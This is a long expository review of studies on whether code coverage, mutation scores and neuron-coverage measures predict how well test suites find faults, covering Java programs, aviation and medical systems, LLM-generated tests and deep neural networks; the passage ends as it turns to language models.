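Inozemtseva and Holmes used mutants to study five Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines. Each program's developers had written between 628 and 7,947 tests. From each program's tests, the researchers drew 1,000 random suites of each size, starting with 3, 10 and 30 tests and going up to 3,000 where the program had enough, for a total of 31,000 suites.

They measured effectiveness in two ways. Raw effectiveness is the share of all the program's mutants that a suite kills. Normalised effectiveness is the share it kills among the mutants in code it runs. A suite that covers half the program and kills 80% of the mutants there has a raw effectiveness of about 40% and a normalised effectiveness of 80%. Before any adjustment for suite size, Kendall's τ between statement coverage and effectiveness was as follows:

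| Program | Raw effectiveness | Normalised effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Apache POI | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Closure | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| HSQLDB | 0.81 | −0.35 |
| JFreeChart | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Joda Time | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The raw correlations are very high. At a τ of 0.94, the suite with higher coverage also kills more mutants in 97% of pairs. But a suite of 1,000 tests will nearly always have higher coverage and kill more mutants than a suite of 3. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites with the same number of tests, the raw correlations were generally moderate, which they define as 0.4 to 0.7, and the normalised ones were generally below 0.4. The results varied widely by program. The raw correlation fell to about zero for Joda Time but stayed between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, where the suite with higher coverage still killed more mutants in 73% to 93% of pairs.

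"Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness" (2014) concluded that coverage helps to find undertested code but is a poor target. Stricter types of coverage were no better than statement coverage at predicting how well a suite detects faults, because the suites ranked in nearly the same order under every type.

The low normalised correlations are weaker evidence against coverage than they seem, because normalising removes the advantage of reaching more code, which is the one thing coverage measures. It leaves only how thoroughly a suite checks the code it reaches. The raw correlations are more relevant for predicting how many faults a suite will find, and "moderate" describes most of them better than the paper's title.

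HSQLDB's negative correlation should also be read with caution. Its developers' tests ran only 27% of its statements but killed 99.6% of its mutants. A test cannot kill a mutant in code it never runs, so the mutants probably came almost entirely from code that the tests ran.

For all five programs, the researchers treated any mutant that the developers' full suite missed as equivalent to the original program. This excluded up to 35% of a program's mutants, some of which were probably real errors that the suite could not detect. The experiment therefore measures how well small suites match the full one, and leaves out the errors most like those that reach users.

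At the same conference, Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014) reported a much stronger relationship in *Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers*. They argued that developers rarely choose between suites for one program and usually want to know whether the single suite they have is good enough. The researchers therefore compared projects, using each project's own tests. They began with 1,254 Java projects from GitHub and obtained both statement coverage and a mutation score for 232 of them. The τ between the two was 0.82, so the project with higher coverage also had the higher mutation score in about 91% of pairs.

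Their best-known figure, an R² of 0.94, does not mean that coverage accounts for 94% of the variation in mutation scores, as it normally would. The researchers forced their fitted line through zero, sensibly reasoning that a suite with no coverage can kill no mutants. But the published statistics match a version of R² that measures variation from zero instead of from the average, and this version is high for almost any two measures with large positive values. It would be about 0.99 even if coverage ranged evenly from 70% to 90% and mutation scores from 60% to 80%, with no connection between them.

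The results for well-tested projects confirm the problem. Among the 41 with at least 80% statement coverage, coverage was much worse at ranking projects (τ fell to 0.46), even though R² rose slightly to 0.95.

Even so, a τ of 0.82 across all the projects is strong, and it does not contradict the other study. Coverage in these projects ranged from almost nothing to almost everything. A suite that runs 10% of a program cannot kill many more than 10% of its mutants, while one that runs 90% usually kills most of them. Gopinath and colleagues offer a simple model in which every statement has the same number of mutants and a test kills every mutant it reaches, so the mutation score equals coverage. Their fitted line was close to this, with a mutation score of about 87% of coverage. Coverage is good for separating barely tested programs from thoroughly tested ones, but less good for ranking suites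 that already reach most of the code or that have the same number of tests.

### Whether to hold suite size fixed

Researchers hold suite size fixed because it could be a confounder, meaning a common cause of both high coverage and high detection. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria*, argue that it need not be one. When a developer sees an untested branch and writes a test for it, the suite grows, and the new test may find a fault. Here, pursuing coverage caused the extra size, so comparing only suites of equal size removes part of the benefit that the researchers want to measure. Alternatively, a developer's wish to test well could increase size, coverage and detection together. The correlation between coverage and detection could shrink under any of these accounts when size is fixed, so the shrinkage does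 not show that size was the real cause.

Fixing suite size also leaves little variation in coverage. If every suite of 100 tests had the same coverage, coverage could not correlate with detection. Random suites drawn from one pool come close to this as they get larger. Their remaining differences in coverage are mostly due to chance, whereas a developer adds tests deliberately to reach particular code.

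Chen and colleagues also question whether the number of tests is a meaningful quantity. A developer can split one long test into ten short ones without changing what is checked or the total running time. Developers also don't write test suites by picking 100 tests at random. These objections limit what we can conclude from Inozemtseva and Holmes's experiment about how developers should write tests. Its result still holds for the narrower task of predicting which of two random suites of equal size will kill more mutants.

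### Why some correlations cannot reach 1

Another problem arises when researchers study one fault at a time. A suite either detects the fault or misses it, while coverage or the mutation score can take many values. Suppose every suite with a score above 60% detects the fault and every suite below 60% misses it. The score then predicts detection perfectly, but the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is below 1 because suites with scores of 65% and 95% have the same outcome, so the points do not lie on a straight line.

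If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest possible correlation is

r_max = exp(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1 − p)),

where p is the share of suites that detect the fault, and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. When half the suites detect the fault, p is 0.5 and z is 0. The top of the fraction is 1 and the bottom is √(2π × 0.25) = 1.253, which gives a ceiling of about 0.80. When a tenth of them detect it, z is 1.28. The top is then 0.440 and the bottom 0.752, so the ceiling is about 0.58. It is the same when nine-tenths detect the fault. A researcher who applied the usual labels would call 0.58 a moderate correlation, although no normally distributed score could do better.

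Chen and colleagues illustrate the effect with a real fault known as Closure-100. The program has a pool of 6,068 tests, of which 23 detect the fault. A random suite containing 10% of the pool has about 607 tests. Each of the 23 has a 90% chance of being outside the suite, and the chance that all of them are outside is about 0.9²³, or 9%. The exact formula is

p = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n),

where N is the number of tests in the pool, K is the number that detect the fault, n is the size of the suite, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. It gives 0.91. The ceiling for this value of p is 0.56.

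Chen and colleagues drew 10,000 random suites of each size and correlated their mutation scores with whether they detected the fault. The table below sets the results beside the chance of detection and the ceiling, calculated with the two formulas:

| Suite size, as a share of the pool | Chance of detecting the fault | Ceiling | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 69% | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 91% | 0.56 | 0.31 |
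| 15% | 98% | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 20% | 99% | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The observed correlation falls by almost three-quarters as suites grow, mainly because nearly all the larger suites detect the fault, leaving very few failures for any score to predict. The correlation stays between 55% and 60% of the ceiling at every size, so the fall doesn't show that the mutation score stops mattering in larger suites.

The ceiling is approximate because real scores may not be normally distributed. Another fault in the study, Lang-51, has only one test that detects it. In suites of 5% of the pool, the observed correlation was 0.57, above the formula's limit of 0.47. The results for this fault also contradict the theory that suite size is a confounder. If size had been the hidden cause, fixing it should have lowered the correlation, but the correlations were between 0.57 and 0.70 when size was fixed and only 0.39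 when it varied.

Chen and colleagues direct this argument mainly at a 2018 study by Papadakis and colleagues, which found only weak correlations between mutation scores and the detection of real faults when suite size was fixed. The ceiling does not explain the result of Inozemtseva and Holmes, because they used rank correlations and measured the share of thousands of mutants that each suite killed, rather than a yes-or-no outcome. The lack of variation at a fixed suite size and the uncertainty about causes affect both studies.

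*Code Coverage and Test Suite Effectiveness* (Kochhar, Thung and Lo, 2015), an earlier study by some of the researchers behind the 100-project field study, measured whether test suites detected real bugs. It used 67 bugs in Apache HTTPClient and 92 in Mozilla Rhino, with tests from the random generator Randoop. For each bug, it compared six suites, ranging from 0.2% of the generated tests to all of them. Statement coverage correlated with detection at 0.57 in HTTPClient and 0.77 in Rhino. A correlation of 0.77 is close to the highest possible between a normally distributed measure and a yes-or-no outcome.

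They did not hold size fixed, but size alone cannot explain the result for Rhino, where the correlation between size and detection was only 0.37. In HTTPClient, size correlated with detection more strongly than coverage did, at 0.70. Randoop generated the tests from the repaired version of each program, so their expected answers came from code without the bug, an advantage that developers lack.

### Choosing tests and discarding them

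Chen and colleagues asked whether coverage helps someone choose tests, which avoided the dispute over correlations. They used 231 real faults in Java programs from Defects4J, a public collection, and the tests that developers had written for those programs. For each fault, they went through the tests in random order, keeping each one that covered something new, until the chosen tests covered everything that the full set did. They repeated this 100 times per fault and compared the chosen tests at each step with a random selection of the same size.

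On average, the tests chosen for coverage were more likely to detect the fault than equally many random tests. Until coverage stopped increasing, they also did at least as well as tests chosen to kill more mutants. This is the best evidence that coverage has some value beyond the number of tests, because the comparison controls for that number without assuming that developers aim for it.

In the same experiment, each full test suite detected its fault, but reduced suites with the same coverage were substantially less likely to detect it. Many of the discarded tests had run the same code in a different way or checked something else about it. When the researchers instead kept enough tests to kill every mutant that the full suite killed, most of the reduced suites still detected the fault.

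These suites were also much larger, so part of their advantage came from having more tests. To allow for this, Chen and colleagues tried choosing tests for coverage until no remaining test added any, then choosing more tests to kill mutants. This method did best of those they compared at every suite size. A team that must run a quick subset of its tests can therefore use coverage to decide which to run first, but unchanged coverage is not a good reason to delete the rest.

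### Covered code whose mutants survive

Mutation scores also help to explain the field data. Ahmed and colleagues found that covered statements and methods later needed about half as many bug fixes as uncovered ones. They also divided the covered code by mutation score, where a low score means that the tests run the code but miss most errors inserted into it.

| | Later fixes per line, statements | Later fixes per line, methods |
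|---|---|---|
| Not covered | 1.20 | 0.87 |
| Covered, mutation score below 25% | 1.16 | 0.90 |
| Covered, mutation score of 25% or more | 0.60 | 0.32 |

Covered code with a low mutation score needed about as many fixes as code that no test ran. Almost all of the difference in fixes between covered and uncovered code came from code whose tests could also detect errors. This is expected if tests reduce defects by revealing them. It is harder to explain if developers tend to test code that was already good, unless they also write stronger checks for it.

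Among whole classes, those with complete statement coverage had more fixes per line than the others (0.90 compared with 0.24), while those with mutation scores of at least 75% had fewer (0.13 compared with 0.46). The mutation score predicted the exact number of fixes hardly better than coverage did, with correlations between −0.12 and −0.16.

### Tests generated to reach a coverage target

Most of these experiments measured the coverage of tests that people had written for other reasons. *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation* (Gay, Staats and colleagues, 2015) studied what happens when coverage is the only goal. It used seven safety-critical systems: four aviation systems from Rockwell Collins, a NASA model of a spacecraft docking, and two parts of a medical infusion pump. A model checker searched for inputs that met each requirement of a coverage criterion. The researchers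 then removed redundant tests and compared each suite with random tests of the same total length.

Each system contained up to 250 planted errors. The table gives median results for suites built to satisfy MC/DC, the strict criterion used in aviation. The oracle checks only the system's outputs in the two middle columns, as is usual in practice, and also checks every internal variable in the last column.

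| System | MC/DC coverage | Faults found | Faults found by random tests | Faults found when checking internal variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display manager 1 | 100% | 18.6% | 36.0% | 88.6% |
| Display manager 2 | 95% | 79.8% | 86.0% | 96.3% |
| Vertical flight guidance | 100% | 59.3% | 78.2% | 100% |
| Lateral flight guidance | 100% | 79.8% | 93.4% | 96.7% |
| Spacecraft docking | 92% | 23.3% | 2.0% | 72.3% |
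| Infusion manager | 92% | 31.6% | 11.3% | 69.6% |
| Infusion alarms | 91% | 40.5% | 14.6% | 78.9% |

In the first display manager, tests with complete MC/DC coverage found fewer than one fault in five, and random tests found about twice as many. An oracle that could see the program's entire internal state would have caught 88.6% of the faults with the MC/DC tests, so most faults disturbed that state without affecting the outputs. The model checker that generated these tests tended to produce only one or two steps per test, with most inputs left at their default values, because that was enough to meet each coverage requirement. The random tests ran for up to ten steps and varied every input, which gave errors more chances to reach the outputs.

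The generated tests did far better than random ones in the last three systems. Large parts of these systems become active only after a particular sequence of inputs, which random tests seldom produced. Even there, the generated tests missed more than half of the faults when they checked only outputs.

Gay and colleagues also generated 1,000 random tests without regard to coverage, then kept only those that increased it. For the first display manager, the resulting suites found 34.7% of the faults, compared with 18.6% for suites generated to achieve coverage, though both had 100% MC/DC coverage. For vertical flight guidance, they found 81.9% instead of 59.3%, with almost identical coverage. Suites with the same coverage can therefore differ greatly in how many faults they find, depending on whether the tests were generated to reach that coverage. In the aviation systems, suites chosen this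 way generally found slightly more faults than random tests of equal length.

One possible remedy is a stricter criterion, Observable MC/DC, which requires each condition to affect something the oracle monitors, not just the decision it belongs to. Suites generated to satisfy it found 90.5% of the faults in the first display manager, up from 18.6%. Most of that gain came from the suites being much longer, since random suites of the same length found 83.5%. The criterion itself added about seven percentage points over random suites, whereas ordinary MC/DC suites did worse than random ones.

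The infusion pump systems also contained ten real faults, which developers had found and repaired in later versions. For the infusion manager, only 1.8% of the tests generated for MC/DC failed on the faulty version when they checked outputs, compared with 27.3% of random tests. These figures measure failing tests rather than faults found, and a single failing test can be enough to expose a fault. Several of the faults were omissions, such as having no way to handle simultaneous requests to start and cancel an infusion. This helps to explain the difference, because a generator that works through the existing code has nothing to direct it to cases the code leaves out.

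### Tests written by language models

Large language models can write unit tests in bulk, so high coverage now takes much less human effort. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes TestGen-LLM, a system at Meta that accepts a generated test only if it builds, passes reliably and increases coverage. Most generated tests fail at least one requirement.

The requirements exclude useless tests, but they also exclude many that would find faults. A test that exposes an existing fault fails on the current code, so the system rejects it unless someone investigates the failure. The system also rejects a test that tries a more revealing input on code that other tests already run, because it adds no coverage. In the experiment by Just and colleagues, about 70% of the tests that caught real faults would not have met a requirement to increase statement coverage. The accepted tests can still catch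 mistakes introduced later into working code.

Newer systems target mutants instead. *Who Verifies the Builder?* describes MuTAP, which prompts a language model to improve its tests by showing it the mutants they failed to kill. Meta's ACH system creates mutants that represent particular kinds of fault, then generates tests to kill them. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that raising the mutation score in this way often raises coverage too. This is expected, since a test must run a mutant's code to kill it.

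Tests can achieve a high mutation score even when their expected answers are wrong. Suppose the averaging function mistakenly adds 1 to the total, so that it returns 3.5 for 2 and 4. A model given only this code may write a test that expects 3.5. The test passes, covers the whole function and kills any mutant that returns a different value for these inputs, but it would fail if someone fixed the function.

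*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) replicates Inozemtseva and Holmes's study with tests written by language models. It examines real bugs as well as mutants, and includes tests that models generated from code containing the bug. For those tests, coverage and the mutation score are both measured with the faulty program as the standard of correctness. A test can expose the bug only if its expected answer comes from somewhere else, such as a written specification or a person who knows what the program should do.

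## Neuron coverage and the experiments that tested it

Code coverage reveals little about a neural network, so testers need something other than lines to count. They also need a different kind of oracle, since networks rarely have a specification that gives the right answer for every input. In 2017, Pei, Cao, Yang and Jana proposed both in a testing system called DeepXplore. It altered images, gave them to several networks trained for the same task, and kept those that at least one network got wrong. It also searched for alterations that raised neuron coverage, in order to test untried behaviour.

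### Neuron coverage in a network of four units

For a test suite T and a threshold t, neuron coverage is

NC(T, t) = (units whose activation exceeds t for at least one test in T) / (all units).

A small network shows how this works. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and is meant to return the larger one. Its four units compute

A = max(0, x₁)
B = max(0, x₂)
C = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
D = max(0, x₂ − x₁),

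and its output is half their sum. Two tests give these results:

| Test | A | B | C | D | Output | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

With a threshold of 0, the first test activates A, B and C, so coverage is 75%. The second activates D and brings coverage to 100%. The network answers both tests correctly, but it is wrong whenever either number is negative. For 3 and −2 it returns 4, because A and B turn negative numbers into 0.

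Neuron coverage treats a unit like a statement and activation like execution. The comparison is loose because a unit below the threshold can still affect the result, unlike a statement that doesn't run, as Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) point out in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*. With a threshold of 1.5, the two tests leave D uncovered, but without D's activation of 1 in the second test, the network would return 1.5 instead of 2.

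The coverage figure also depends heavily on the threshold. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, measured coverage in eight networks after scaling each layer's activations to between 0 and 1. On unaltered test images, it averaged 86% with a threshold of 0, 23% with 0.2, 5% with 0.5 and 1% with 0.75. Code coverage has no such setting, because a statement either runs or it doesn't.

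### Later measures

DeepGauge, a 2018 paper by Ma and colleagues, introduced several measures that use more of the information in each activation. Most of them start from the lowest and highest activation of each unit on the training data. Suppose the developers trained the four-unit network on numbers from 0 to 4, so every unit's activation ranged from 0 to 4. The formulas below follow *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022).

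k-multisection coverage divides each unit's training range into k equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. With N units,

KMNC = (sections reached) / (k × N).

With k = 4 there are 16 sections. The two tests reach eight of them, or 50%, if a value on a dividing line belongs to the higher section.

Boundary coverage and strong-activation coverage count activations outside the training range. If the tests push U units above their highest training activation and L units below their lowest, then

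NBC = (U + L) / (2N) and SNAC = U / N.

Boundary coverage and strong-activation coverage are both zero for the two tests. Adding a test with inputs 3 and −2 raises C to 5, which brings strong-activation coverage to 25% and exposes the fault. Inputs 6 and 5 push both A and B out of range, but the network correctly returns 6. With inputs −1 and −2, every unit stays in range, yet the network returns 0.5 instead of −1. An unusual activation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an error. Boundary coverage cannot exceed 50% here because no unit can fall below 0, so half of what it measures is unreachable, like code that no input can execute.

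Top-k coverage ignores fixed ranges and compares the units in a layer with each other:

TKNC = (units among the k most active in their layer for at least one test) / N.

With k = 1, the first test covers A and the second covers B, so coverage is 50%. C or D can be more active than every other unit only if one of the numbers is negative, so a tester who aimed for full top-1 coverage of this network would find the fault. A related measure counts the different combinations of top units.

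Surprise adequacy, which Kim, Feldt and Yoo introduced in 2019, compares all the activations an input causes with those the training data caused. One version estimates how likely the input's activations are, given the training data, and others measure their distance from the training activations. Surprise coverage divides the range of scores into buckets and reports the share of buckets that the tests' scores fall into. Yuan and colleagues found that one distance-based version took more than 12 hours to assess a single test suite for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, because it compared every test with a million training images.

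Yuan and colleagues proposed a measure of their own, NeuraL Coverage or NLC, which does away with thresholds and sections. It uses covariance, which is positive if two units tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. A unit's covariance with itself is its variance, a measure of how widely its activations spread. For a layer l with m units, NLC adds up the sizes of all the covariances and divides by m². It then adds the layers together:

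NLC = Σₗ (1/mₗ²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|.

In the two tests of the four-unit network, the activations of A, B, C and D differ from their averages by 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.5. The absolute values of the covariances sum to (1 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5)² = 9, and dividing by 16 gives 0.56.

These measures keep different parts of the comparison with code:

| Measure | Result for the two tests | What it keeps from code coverage |
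|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage (t = 0) | 100% | A finite list of parts to activate |
| k-multisection (k = 4) | 50% | A finite list, with several ranges of values for each part |
| Boundary | 0% | A finite list of values outside the training range, some of them unreachable |
| Strong activation | 0% | The same, for high values only |
| Top-k (k = 1) | 50% | A finite list of parts, each of which must outrank others |
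| Surprise coverage | Depends on the training data and the buckets | A finite list of buckets, with no link to particular parts |
| NLC | 0.56 | Neither a list nor a maximum, only higher scores for more varied activations |

Sign-sign coverage is the closest counterpart to MC/DC. It requires a pair of inputs for which one unit in a layer and one unit in the next layer change sign, while every other unit in the first layer keeps its sign. Yuan and colleagues found this impractical for modern networks, partly because it requires comparing tests in pairs. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists more than a dozen measures published between 2017 and 2024.

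### Coverage and the robustness of trained networks

Experiments on these measures define quality in several ways. Li and colleagues (2019) used the simplest definition, the number of natural images a network misclassifies, and found that it did not correlate strongly with coverage.

Most others have used adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that the network gives a different answer. The oracle is the assumption that so small a change should not affect the right answer. Attack algorithms usually find these changes by calculating how each pixel affects the network's error and adjusting the pixels to increase that error. A network is robust if such changes seldom alter its answer.

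Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether coverage could identify robust networks. They trained 25 networks from four families to recognise either handwritten digits (MNIST) or small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They attacked each network with three methods, then retrained it separately on the examples from each attack, producing 75 more networks. The work took more than 6,100 GPU hours.

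They measured robustness with the CLEVER score, which estimates how much an image can change before the network's answer might change, and the Lipschitz constant, which measures how sharply the output can respond to a change in the input. Neuron coverage had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. Its correlation with the CLEVER score was negative, with Kendall's τ between −0.16 and −0.29. At −0.29, the network with higher coverage was the less robust one in nearly 65% of pairs. The only positive correlation with robustness was a weak one for strong-activation coverage on CIFAR-10.

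Dong and colleagues tested all the networks for each task on the same images, so any difference in coverage came from the networks, not the tests. Their study therefore resembles the comparison of 100 Java projects more than the experiments on test suites. Its result is evidence against using coverage to rank networks, but it can't show whether a suite with higher coverage would find more failures in a given network. The networks also differed in design, and results for the GoogLeNet family often contradicted those for the others.

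The same study also compared the changes in coverage and robustness after retraining. Adding adversarial examples to the tests raised coverage by different amounts for different networks, but those amounts did not correlate with the gains in robustness, except for a negative correlation for top-k coverage on CIFAR-10. Dong and colleagues suggest that the measures may be too easy to satisfy. They cite earlier work in which a few inputs achieved high neuron coverage, and another study that found adversarial examples throughout the regions that coverage measures define. If a region contains both harmless and adversarial inputs, testing one input from it gives little evidence about the others.

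### Searching for higher coverage

Harel-Canada and colleagues asked what happens when a test generator tries to increase neuron coverage. They modified two standard attacks, which normally look for a small change that makes the network wrong. The modified version of one of them minimises

(a term that falls as the network's error grows) + (size of the change) + λ × (unevenness of the activations).

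The last term encourages idle units to become active, and λ weights this against causing an error. The researchers generated 2,095 suites of 100 images each for eight networks, which recognised digits, classified photographs or steered a car. For each combination of network, attack and threshold, they correlated coverage with three outcomes: the share of images the network got wrong, how realistic the images looked according to two automatic scores, and how evenly its answers were spread over the possible classes.

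| Outcome | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images misclassified | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Realism of the images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Evenness of the answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

They concluded that increasing coverage makes it harder to generate an effective test suite. For misclassification, the individual results are more mixed than that conclusion suggests. They called a correlation "strong" if it was at least 0.7, but five of the eight results for one network, ResNet56, were between 0.52 and 0.59. Eight of the 64 combinations produced no correlation. With a threshold above 0, the average correlations across networks were all between −0.08 and 0.09, so coverage was closer to uninformative than to harmful.

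Changing the threshold at which a unit counts as active could even reverse the sign of the correlation between coverage and misclassification on the same test suites. For one digit-recognition network under one of the attacks, the correlation was −0.67 with a threshold of 0 and 0.76 with a threshold of 0.2.

There is clearer evidence that pursuing coverage makes the attacks less successful. Without the extra term, they succeeded on 65% of images on average. The rate fell to 53% when λ was 1 and to 35% when λ was 100,000, partly because an algorithm that gives more weight to activating units gives less to causing errors. The result doesn't show that a suite with high coverage is worse if the coverage came about in some other way. Gay and colleagues found a similar difference in the aviation systems they tested.

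### Retraining on inputs that raise coverage

Developers can also improve a network by adding the inputs it got wrong to its training data, with the right answers, and retraining it. Shenao Yan and colleagues (2020) examined whether coverage helps to choose these inputs. They used DeepHunter, a tool that rotates, blurs or otherwise alters images and keeps those that increase coverage. They added misclassified images from DeepHunter in stages to build training sets with increasing coverage, and retrained the network on each set. The network's quality did not improve steadily as coverage rose.

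Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger network and a fourth dataset, of satellite images, and got the same result. In a more direct comparison, they also retrained some networks on misclassified images that increased coverage and others on misclassified images that did not. If coverage identified the more useful failures, the first group should have ended up better. The groups did not differ significantly on any of 11 measures of quality, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. Several of the p-values are identical, which suggests that the test compared only a few networks, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

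Both studies found that attacks using the network's internal calculations produced more misclassified images than DeepHunter did (p < 0.001 in the larger study). Coverage is therefore a poor guide for someone who only wants many failures, but the two methods find different failures. When Yang and colleagues retrained networks on the attack images, the networks did worse than before on DeepHunter's images (p = 0.024), and retraining on DeepHunter's images did not fix the failures that the attacks had found.

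One possible explanation was that DeepHunter can rotate and blur images, while the attacks can only adjust pixel values. Yang and colleagues therefore restricted DeepHunter to adjustments such as brightness and noise. Retraining on the attack images still did not fix the failures DeepHunter found. Retraining on either the attack images or DeepHunter's images also lowered accuracy on ordinary images.

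Dong and colleagues offer a reason why such repairs are unreliable. A programmer can usually fix a bug by correcting the responsible code and leaving the rest alone. Retraining, however, adjusts weights throughout the network, and the result may behave like a new network with different failures. Even if a test suite found every kind of failure, retraining on them would not guarantee a better network.

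### Stronger results for some measures

Some researchers have reached more favourable conclusions. Ming Yan and colleagues judged the measures by how effective the tests were and found uses for some of them. The strongest results came from Yuan and colleagues, who argued that earlier measures had failed because they assessed each unit separately. They set out eight requirements for a better measure, including that it should use exact activations, account for how units vary together, need little computation to update and have no settings to choose. By their own assessment, only their measure, NLC, met all eight.

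They tested it by creating suites whose order they believed they knew. For CIFAR-10, they started with the 10,000 real test images. They then took 100 of these and added slight random noise to make 10,000 altered copies, and did the same again to make 100,000. They reasoned that the real images were the most varied and the 10,000 copies the least. The table shows how much each suite added to the coverage that the training data had already achieved on a network called ResNet50:

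| Measure | 10,000 real images | 100,000 copies | 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage (t = 0.75) | 2.15% | 4.54% | 2.52% |
| k-multisection (k = 100) | 8.52% | 28.37% | 26.96% |
| Strong activation | 0% | 2.62% | 0.97% |
| NLC | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

Most of the older measures gave the highest score to the largest suite, although it contained only 100 different pictures. NLC ranked the suites in the expected order for all three image classifiers on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and for a network that classified the sentiment of film reviews.

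NLC also rose when the suite consisted of adversarial examples. On ResNet50, the real images added 1.0 and the examples from two attacks added 2.4 and 22.9. Neuron coverage fell when it should have risen, from 2.15% for the real images to 0.90% and 1.43% for the adversarial examples. Strong-activation coverage rose from 0% to 2.73% and 23.22%, but it appeared to respond to the alteration of the images rather than to the network's errors. When Yuan and colleagues altered 1,000 images with the first attack's methods without changing the network's answers, strong-activation coverage still rose to 2.30%.

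In a third experiment, a program altered images at random and kept only those that raised a given measure. Each run ended after 10,000 rounds or six hours.

| Guide for the search | Misclassified / kept, CIFAR-10 | Misclassified / kept, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,730 / 10,000 | 6,448 / 10,000 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,063 / 1,817 | 3,309 / 4,157 |
| k-multisection | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Strong activation | 5 / 8 | 8 / 10 |
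| NLC | 8,716 / 10,000 | 9,975 / 10,000 |

Guiding the search with NLC nearly doubled the number of failures on CIFAR-10, and its images scored best for realism. The unguided search had no limit on how far it could alter an image, which should have made errors easier to produce, so NLC's advantage in numbers is probably real. Neuron coverage produced fewer failures in total than no guidance, because few altered images activated a new unit. But a larger share of the images it kept were failures, 59% compared with 47% on CIFAR-10.

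### The dispute over NLC

In January 2026, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues published a detailed critique of this work, *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*. Two of them, Kim and Yoo, had helped create surprise adequacy, one of the measures that NLC had outperformed, but their main objections are mathematical, so anyone can check them.

They argue that adding tests should never reduce coverage, since a new test cannot undo what earlier ones did. Variance, however, can fall when tests are added. Suppose two tests give a unit activations of 10 and −10, for a variance of 100. Adding two more tests, with activations of 5 and −5, lowers the variance to 62.5.

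Yuan and colleagues had noticed this problem and dealt with it by ignoring any input that would lower the score. The score then depends on the order of the tests. If 10 and −10 come first, the program ignores 5 and −5 and the score stays at 100. If 5 and −5 come first, the score is 25, and adding 10 and −10 raises it to only 62.5. Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times to measure this effect. The lowest score was up to 4.22% below the highest for CIFAR-10 and up to 10.42% below it for ImageNet.

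A variation of 10% could easily change which of two similar suites scores higher, but it is too small to explain the earlier results. On ImageNet, the real images had raised ResNet50's score by 6,006, while the larger set of copies had raised it by 113.

Other objections concern what the number means. NLC has no maximum, so it cannot tell a developer what remains untested or when to stop. It is supposed to combine information from every layer, but the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in every network that Kim and colleagues examined. Adding up covariances also hides how the units are related. Kim and colleagues give these two tables of covariances for three units:

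| | First case | | | Second case | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
| Unit 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Unit 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Unit 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Unit 2 varies with both of the other units in the first case and with neither in the second. Both tables add up to 16, so NLC gives them the same score. Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant instead, which reflects the volume over which the activations spread. It is 56 in the first case and 48 in the second. But the determinant is zero whenever one unit never changes or a layer has at least as many units as the suite has tests, so it would be zero for the four-unit network and its two tests. Kim and colleagues do not claim that the determinant solves the other problems.

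Kim and colleagues also question how Yuan and colleagues ranked the suites. The diversity a person sees in a set of images may differ from the diversity of the network's responses to them. Kim and colleagues compared the distribution of activations for the full CIFAR-10 test set with those for sets of noisy copies. Copies of 100 randomly chosen images were nearly 200 times closer to the full set than copies of 100 similar images were. Measured by the network's activations, 100 random images may therefore preserve much of the variety that Yuan and colleagues assumed was lost.

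Another part of the ranking relied on the assumption that altered images make a weak test if they leave the network's answers unchanged. Kim and colleagues disagreed, because such images lie closer to the point where the answer would change. They created 101 mutants by planting mistakes developers typically make in a network and its training. The altered images killed 46 mutants and the originals killed 44. This is a weak counterexample because a difference of two could easily be chance. The comparisons also differed, since Kim and colleagues appear to have altered the whole test set, whereas Yuan and colleagues had compared 1,000 altered images with 10,000 originals.

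The critique does not dispute one of the best results for NLC. Kim and colleagues accept that the experiment on guided searches was properly designed, and agree that NLC could be useful for generating tests. A search needs only a signal that tends to point towards failures, not the fixed maximum that a developer would need to judge whether testing is complete.

### Neuron coverage in language models

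Nearly all of this work used image classifiers, but in *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) applied seven measures to language models, including BERT, T5 and a version of Llama with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Because these models process a text as a series of short pieces, the researchers averaged each unit's activation over the whole text.

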